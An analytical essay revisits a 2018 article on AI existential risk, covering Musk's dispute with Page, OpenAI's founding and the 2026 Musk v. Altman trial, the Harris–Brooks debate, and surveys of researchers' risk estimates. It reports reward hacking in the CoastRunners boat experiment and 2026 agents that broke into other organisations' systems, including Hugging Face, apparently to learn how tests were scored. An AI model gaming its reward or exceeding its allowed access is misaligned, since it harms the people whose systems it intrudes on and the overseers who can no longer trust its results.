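Both halves have problems. Musk told the same panel that a machine as clever as the most inventive human might surpass all of humanity within days. If so, a faster connection would not help people keep up for long, because their brains would be the slow part. Wide access to AI has the same weakness as the "balance of power" that Zuckerberg recommended in 2026, and it also increases the number of people who could lose control of the technology.

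Chalmers describes the event on his website, under *conversations, debates, and panels*, as a "very male and very crowded" discussion that "didn't really work" despite its cast.

The conference's main product, which Metz does not mention, was the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements about how people should develop and use AI. They cover subjects ranging from research funding to weapons and the control of self-improving systems. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* reports 1,797 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from others, and names Musk and Stephen Hawking among the signatories. The principles are not binding, and one attendee who supported them told the Future of Life Institute that they were "top level" and that it would take work to clarify them.

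### DeepMind, Larry Page and the founding of OpenAI

Conn also lists Google co-founder Larry Page among those who came to Asilomar. Page does not appear in Metz's 2018 article, but he is central to the history that Metz and three colleagues published in 2023. In the 2018 article, Musk helps to found OpenAI to build superintelligence with safeguards, which "clearly aligned him with Mr. Bostrom". In the 2023 history, he founds it because he has quarrelled with Page and lost DeepMind to Google.

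Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis warned him about superintelligent machines. TIME, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reports that he put in $5 million as a way to monitor the lab. When Google wanted to buy DeepMind, Musk tried to stop the sale. According to Isaacson's account, quoted in Fortune (2023), he told Hassabis, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Google completed the purchase in January 2014. Musk made a profit but lost his stake, and with it his best way to monitor AI, months before he told CNBC that June that he liked to keep an eye on the technology.

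Zuckerberg could have bought DeepMind if he had accepted the founders' ban on military use and their demand for an independent board. His refusal fits the opinions he later expressed, but it is weak evidence that he held them, because many chief executives would hesitate to buy a laboratory and let outsiders oversee its most important work. Google accepted both conditions when it bought DeepMind, but they achieved little. The board first met on 14 August 2015, nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. The ban on military use has not lasted, since Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon covers Gemini, which its DeepMind division develops.

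Musk and Page quarrelled by a fire pit in the Napa Valley, at a party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015. According to Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, Page said that humans would one day merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator. They founded OpenAI by the end of the year.

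Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Rivlin (2025), in a book on the AI industry, dates it to the summer of 2015, as the New York Times does. Musk and Page may well have had the argument more than once, since TIME describes Musk raising the subject with Page "almost obsessively". The date matters because a quarrel in 2013 would help explain why Musk opposed the sale of DeepMind, but would be less directly connected to the founding of OpenAI two years later.

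It is also unclear what ended Musk and Page's friendship. Metz and colleagues say the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, and Musk called the insult "the last straw". But Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk testified in 2026 that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Sutskever, one of Google's best scientists. The recruitment is at least as likely a cause as the insult.

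Musk's concern for safety may have been sincere despite the quarrel. If he believed that superintelligence was coming and that Page did not mind whether humans survived it, he had a good reason to keep it out of Page's hands. Yet DeepMind's founders took the risk more seriously than almost anyone else in the industry, and Hassabis had introduced Musk to the danger. Musk's rival lab put pressure on them to move faster. Musk could answer that DeepMind now belonged to Google, which an ethics board could not restrain, and the history of DeepMind's two conditions partly supports this.

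### Musk's exit and *Musk v. Altman*

In January 2017 Musk told the Asilomar audience that power over AI should be widely distributed. By the end of that year he was trying to take control of OpenAI. Metz and colleagues, citing four people familiar with the matter, report that he planned to turn OpenAI into a commercial operation that would join forces with Tesla and use Tesla's supercomputers. When Altman and others resisted, he quit, announcing his departure to the staff in February 2018.

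That was about four months before the article appeared, yet a reader would assume that Musk was still involved. Metz may not have known about the attempted takeover, which he reported only in 2023, but he could more easily have mentioned the departure. The article dwells on Musk's inconsistencies, and the departure would have been a better example of them than his telephone call to LeCun.

Musk may have concluded that a charity could not afford to compete with Google. His former partners soon reached the same conclusion. They urgently needed new financing after he left, and in 2019 they raised $1 billion in a deal with Microsoft, with a for-profit company under the original non-profit. Both sides had accepted that the organization needed commercial money, but they disagreed over who should control OpenAI.

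Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying its charitable mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 with Musk as the first witness. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he testified that AI could end up "killing us all" if people who wanted to profit from it had any control over it. He later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit. His testimony is also hard to reconcile with his 2017 plan to make OpenAI a business.

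Musk traced OpenAI's origin to Page. According to Dawn, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk gave this account in a lawsuit he was trying to win, and it is harsher than the 2023 history, in which Page predicts competition between intelligences but does not say that he would welcome human extinction. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* (2026) reports the argument of OpenAI's lawyer that Musk wanted "the keys to the kingdom" and sued because he did not get them.

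The jury never had to choose between these explanations. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, its nine members unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. They applied a three-year statute of limitations and did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). They found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its verdict and dismissed the case, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the decision a "terrible precedent" and, according to PBS (2026), vowed to appeal.

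## The Palm Springs debate and what AI researchers believed

The article's fullest argument about superintelligence took place one evening at the Palm Springs conference in March 2018. Sam Harris said that the world was in an arms race towards AI and that researchers might not have time to make superintelligence safe. Rodney Brooks told Harris he had made this up, and implied that it was unscientific because nobody could prove it right or wrong. "I would take this personally, if it actually made sense," Harris replied. A moderator stopped them and asked for questions. Oren Etzioni took the microphone and promised not to grandstand. Then, with Brooks urging him on, he walked onto the stage and criticised Harris for three minutes.

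Metz quotes only a line or two each from Harris and Brooks. Both had explained their views at length before they met, and they disagreed about less than the shouting suggests.

### Harris's argument

Harris gave his version in June 2016 in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He assumes that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence. If all three are true, machines will eventually overtake people, however slow the progress. Like Bostrom, he does not assume that the machines would be malicious.

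These arguments don't establish when superintelligence will arrive, so Harris relies on the race to build it to make the problem urgent. Whoever builds it first will dominate the world, or at least expects to. Building it is probably easier than building it safely, and competitors in a hurry will do the easier thing first. This argument depends on safety taking extra time. In 2026, Zuckerberg in effect denied that it does when he argued that customers would make labs build obedient models.

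Harris also claims that a six-month lead would be worth 500,000 years, though the race argument doesn't depend on this figure. He gets the figure by assuming that a machine with circuits a million times faster than neurons would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. But fast circuits don't guarantee fast thought, because a program may need an enormous number of steps for one idea, and research often has to wait for experiments.

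He is more persuasive on delay. Suppose superintelligence is *T* years away and learning to control it takes *S* years. People are in trouble if *S* is larger than *T*, and in 2016 nobody knew either number, so a large *T* was reassuring only to someone who had reason to think *S* was small. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) puts human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but argues that research should begin anyway because the safety work would probably take several decades. Starting early can mean preparing for the wrong kind of machine, though, and some of the projects Musk paid for in 2015 may have done so, since few of them dealt with deep learning.

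### Brooks's reply

In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) wrote that human-like general AI was "of course" possible in principle and that he would never have gone into the field otherwise. But he thought it was very far off, and that people might not be clever enough to build it.

Brooks illustrates his complaint about untestable claims well. If Isaac Newton were shown an iPhone, he would have no idea of its limits. He might suppose that it could turn lead into gold, and would never guess that it needed recharging. When a technology is that remote, people can claim it has any power they like, and no evidence counts against them. Brooks was tired of hearing that he did not understand how powerful superintelligence would be, which, as he pointed out, is not an argument. His complaint applies fairly to Harris's 500,000 years.

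Brooks also rejected the standard example of a machine that is told to make paper clips and converts everything within reach into them. He argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. This argument is much weaker. A machine whose training had rewarded only paper clips could understand that people objected and carry on, just as many tobacco executives kept selling cigarettes after they understood that smoking caused lung cancer.

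A better argument is that superintelligence will not arrive suddenly. Brooks wrote that long before any machine wants to get rid of people, there will be less intelligent belligerent machines, and before those the "really grumpy machines", and that people will adjust as they go. If so, there will be warnings, but people have to act on them, and the race Harris described is a reason to fear that companies won't.

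### Whether the danger has to be testable

No one can yet test whether people could control a superintelligent machine. They will find out if someone builds one, but they might not survive a bad result, which is why Musk called for early regulation.

In a 2016 MIT Technology Review article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that people often prepare for disasters that have not happened. They compared the study of AI risk with the work of nuclear engineers who analyse possible meltdowns. They also recalled that Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The comparison with reactors is only partly apt, because engineers can work out how a core would overheat from well-tested physics, and in 2018 nobody had a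 comparable theory of superintelligent machines. The Rutherford example shows that an expert can be wrong to dismiss a technology, but it is a single case chosen because he was wrong, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

It seems more reasonable to ask that a precaution be supported by some evidence that people can check today, and by more evidence if it is more burdensome. Spending a few million dollars on research doesn't need much, whereas a worldwide halt to AI would need a great deal. In 2018, people could check only some parts of Harris's case, such as whether companies were racing and whether existing systems strayed from what their makers intended. They also couldn't check Brooks's claim that the paper-clip machine could not exist in "any version of the real world".

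He did offer some benchmarks that people could check. In 2017, he wrote, no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Software that recognised people playing Frisbee in a photograph could not answer whether a person can eat one. Current models can do both. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, includes a comment by the computer scientist Dawn Song that AI agents can now find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software.

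This progress weakens Etzioni's argument more than Brooks's, because Etzioni relied on the limits of 2018 AI systems, and those limits have largely disappeared. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes another of his objections, that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". He was right that intelligence does not automatically bring autonomy, but companies have since added autonomy on purpose because autonomous agents are useful.

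### "Very much a fringe argument"

Etzioni told the audience that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not researchers working on AI. Taken literally, that was false. The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had already listed prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, and Russell, Bart Selman and DeepMind's founders had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Whether such people were a fringe depends on how many researchers shared their view.

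Researchers might disagree about three things: when superintelligence will come, how likely it is to end in disaster, and whether anyone should work on safety now. Etzioni's own survey covered only the first. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, wrote to 193 of its fellows on his behalf in March 2016. It gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 said never.

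Etzioni published the results under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had not asked the experts whether it was a threat. He had treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and counted everyone who gave a later date as unworried, including Russell, who was worried. They wrote that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change. They also noted that three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

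Their counter-evidence was less decisive than they made it sound. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity or catastrophic. That figure combines ordinary bad outcomes with extinction. The two sides' surveys barely conflict on dates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050, and most respondents also put it more than 25 years away.

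In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he stood by his data. Metz quotes both Dafoe and Etzioni on how researchers felt about the risk but does not mention that the two had argued over this same question in print 19 months earlier.

Better evidence of researchers' views existed by the time of the Palm Springs debate. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent put a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one. But most thought work on the control problem Russell describes was less valuable than other work in the field. Etzioni could fairly have said that few of his colleagues thought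 the matter urgent, but it was wrong to call the concern "fringe."

The same survey's combined forecast for human-level AI was about 2062, but respondents disagreed too widely for any single date to represent the experts' view. Slate Star Codex pointed out that some were practically certain it would arrive by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

Grace's team surveyed researchers again in October 2023 and received 2,778 replies, from about one in seven of those invited. The forecast date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on how the question was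 worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, a range that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also cites. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers brought their dates forward by about 15 years, while the median estimate of disaster stayed at 5%. The samples and wording differed, but opinion seems to have changed mainly on timing.

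In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most-cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Seven of the nine people from the Asilomar superintelligence panel also signed, including Harris. The signatures show that some of the field's leading researchers were worried, but not how common the worry was among other researchers. Critics noted that some signatories were still funding the technology and stood to gain if the public thought it more powerful than it was.

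A team at University College London asked over 4,000 rank-and-file researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, existential risk was not the main answer. This doesn't contradict Grace's results, because a person can worry about extinction but worry more about something else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of the AI experts in a smaller survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point about gathering resources and resisting shutdown, so many experts on both sides had probably not studied the case for the danger.

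Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a much stronger measure than the extra safety research that 48% had wanted in 2016.

### AlphaGo and the date of the future

Metz cites AlphaGo as evidence that experts can be badly wrong about timing. The program used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to judge positions, and it improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

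LeCun made a different mistake, about what already existed. Two weeks before DeepMind announced its win, he said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. It had beaten Fan Hui months earlier, but DeepMind had kept the result secret. A leading researcher at one lab did not know what a rival lab had built, which is a problem for anyone who expects scientists to raise the alarm in time.

One AI advance that came early doesn't show that AI advances usually do. Brooks had a good counterexample in self-driving cars. A van drove itself for 20 kilometres on a German motorway in 1987, and thirty years later nobody had deployed the technology. He also denied that AlphaGo was a step towards general intelligence, since it couldn't have coped with a small change in the rules of Go, whereas a good human player would adapt. That was true of AlphaGo but is much less true of later language models, which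 handle tasks that nobody trained them for specifically.

### How a boat learned to go in circles

In December 2016, OpenAI described an experiment with the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The researchers wanted a program that would win races. They rewarded it for its score, which seemed a reasonable stand-in because people who race well usually score well.

However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The program began by trying moves more or less at random, and training strengthened whatever raised the score. It eventually found a lagoon where three targets reappeared soon after being knocked over, so the boat could hit them repeatedly by turning in a circle. As a made-up example, if each target is worth one point, a two-minute race past 40 targets earns 40 points, while hitting three targets every six seconds earns 60 in the same time. Crashing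 lost no points, so training didn't discourage it. The boat caught fire, rammed others and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players.

Anyone who had looked closely at the scoring could have predicted this behaviour, which Metz calls "unpredictability". The researchers could easily have fixed it by rewarding progress round the course. Such problems are harder to fix when nobody can write down exactly what they want, or when the system is so capable that people don't notice the shortcut. Brooks had seen the same fault in web advertisements that offer flights to someone who has just bought a ticket. He blamed badly designed evaluation functions and saw no sign of dangerous intelligence. He was right about the advertisements, but making a system more intelligent would not fix its evaluation function.

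Models in 2026 have looked for more serious shortcuts. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that intruded on other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

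### Whether the critics moved

The sceptics in the article have mostly not moved towards Musk's view. LeCun still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at practically zero. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's view that the world was not on the verge of replacing scientists with AI programs or eliminating coding as a job. Others share their scepticism. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas (a vice president at Google) and Lajoie argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing to society today.

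The shift came largely from people Metz does not mention. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. The same month, the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

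Harris's argument about an AI race, a danger Brooks had accused him of making up, has also found supporters inside the labs. *Pacing the Frontier*, by lab employees including OpenAI's chief scientist, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

In 2018, Hassabis thought the threat was real but decades away, and that people should use "the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare. Safety groups like the one at his own lab fitted that view.

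Hassabis has since changed his mind about the date. In October 2026, *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal reported that he expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, but a machine that passed it could presumably do AI research too. His lab benefits from high expectations, which is a reason to discount his forecast, but he was running the same lab in 2018, when he spoke of decades. On his new estimate, the time for calm preparation would run out by about the end of 2029.
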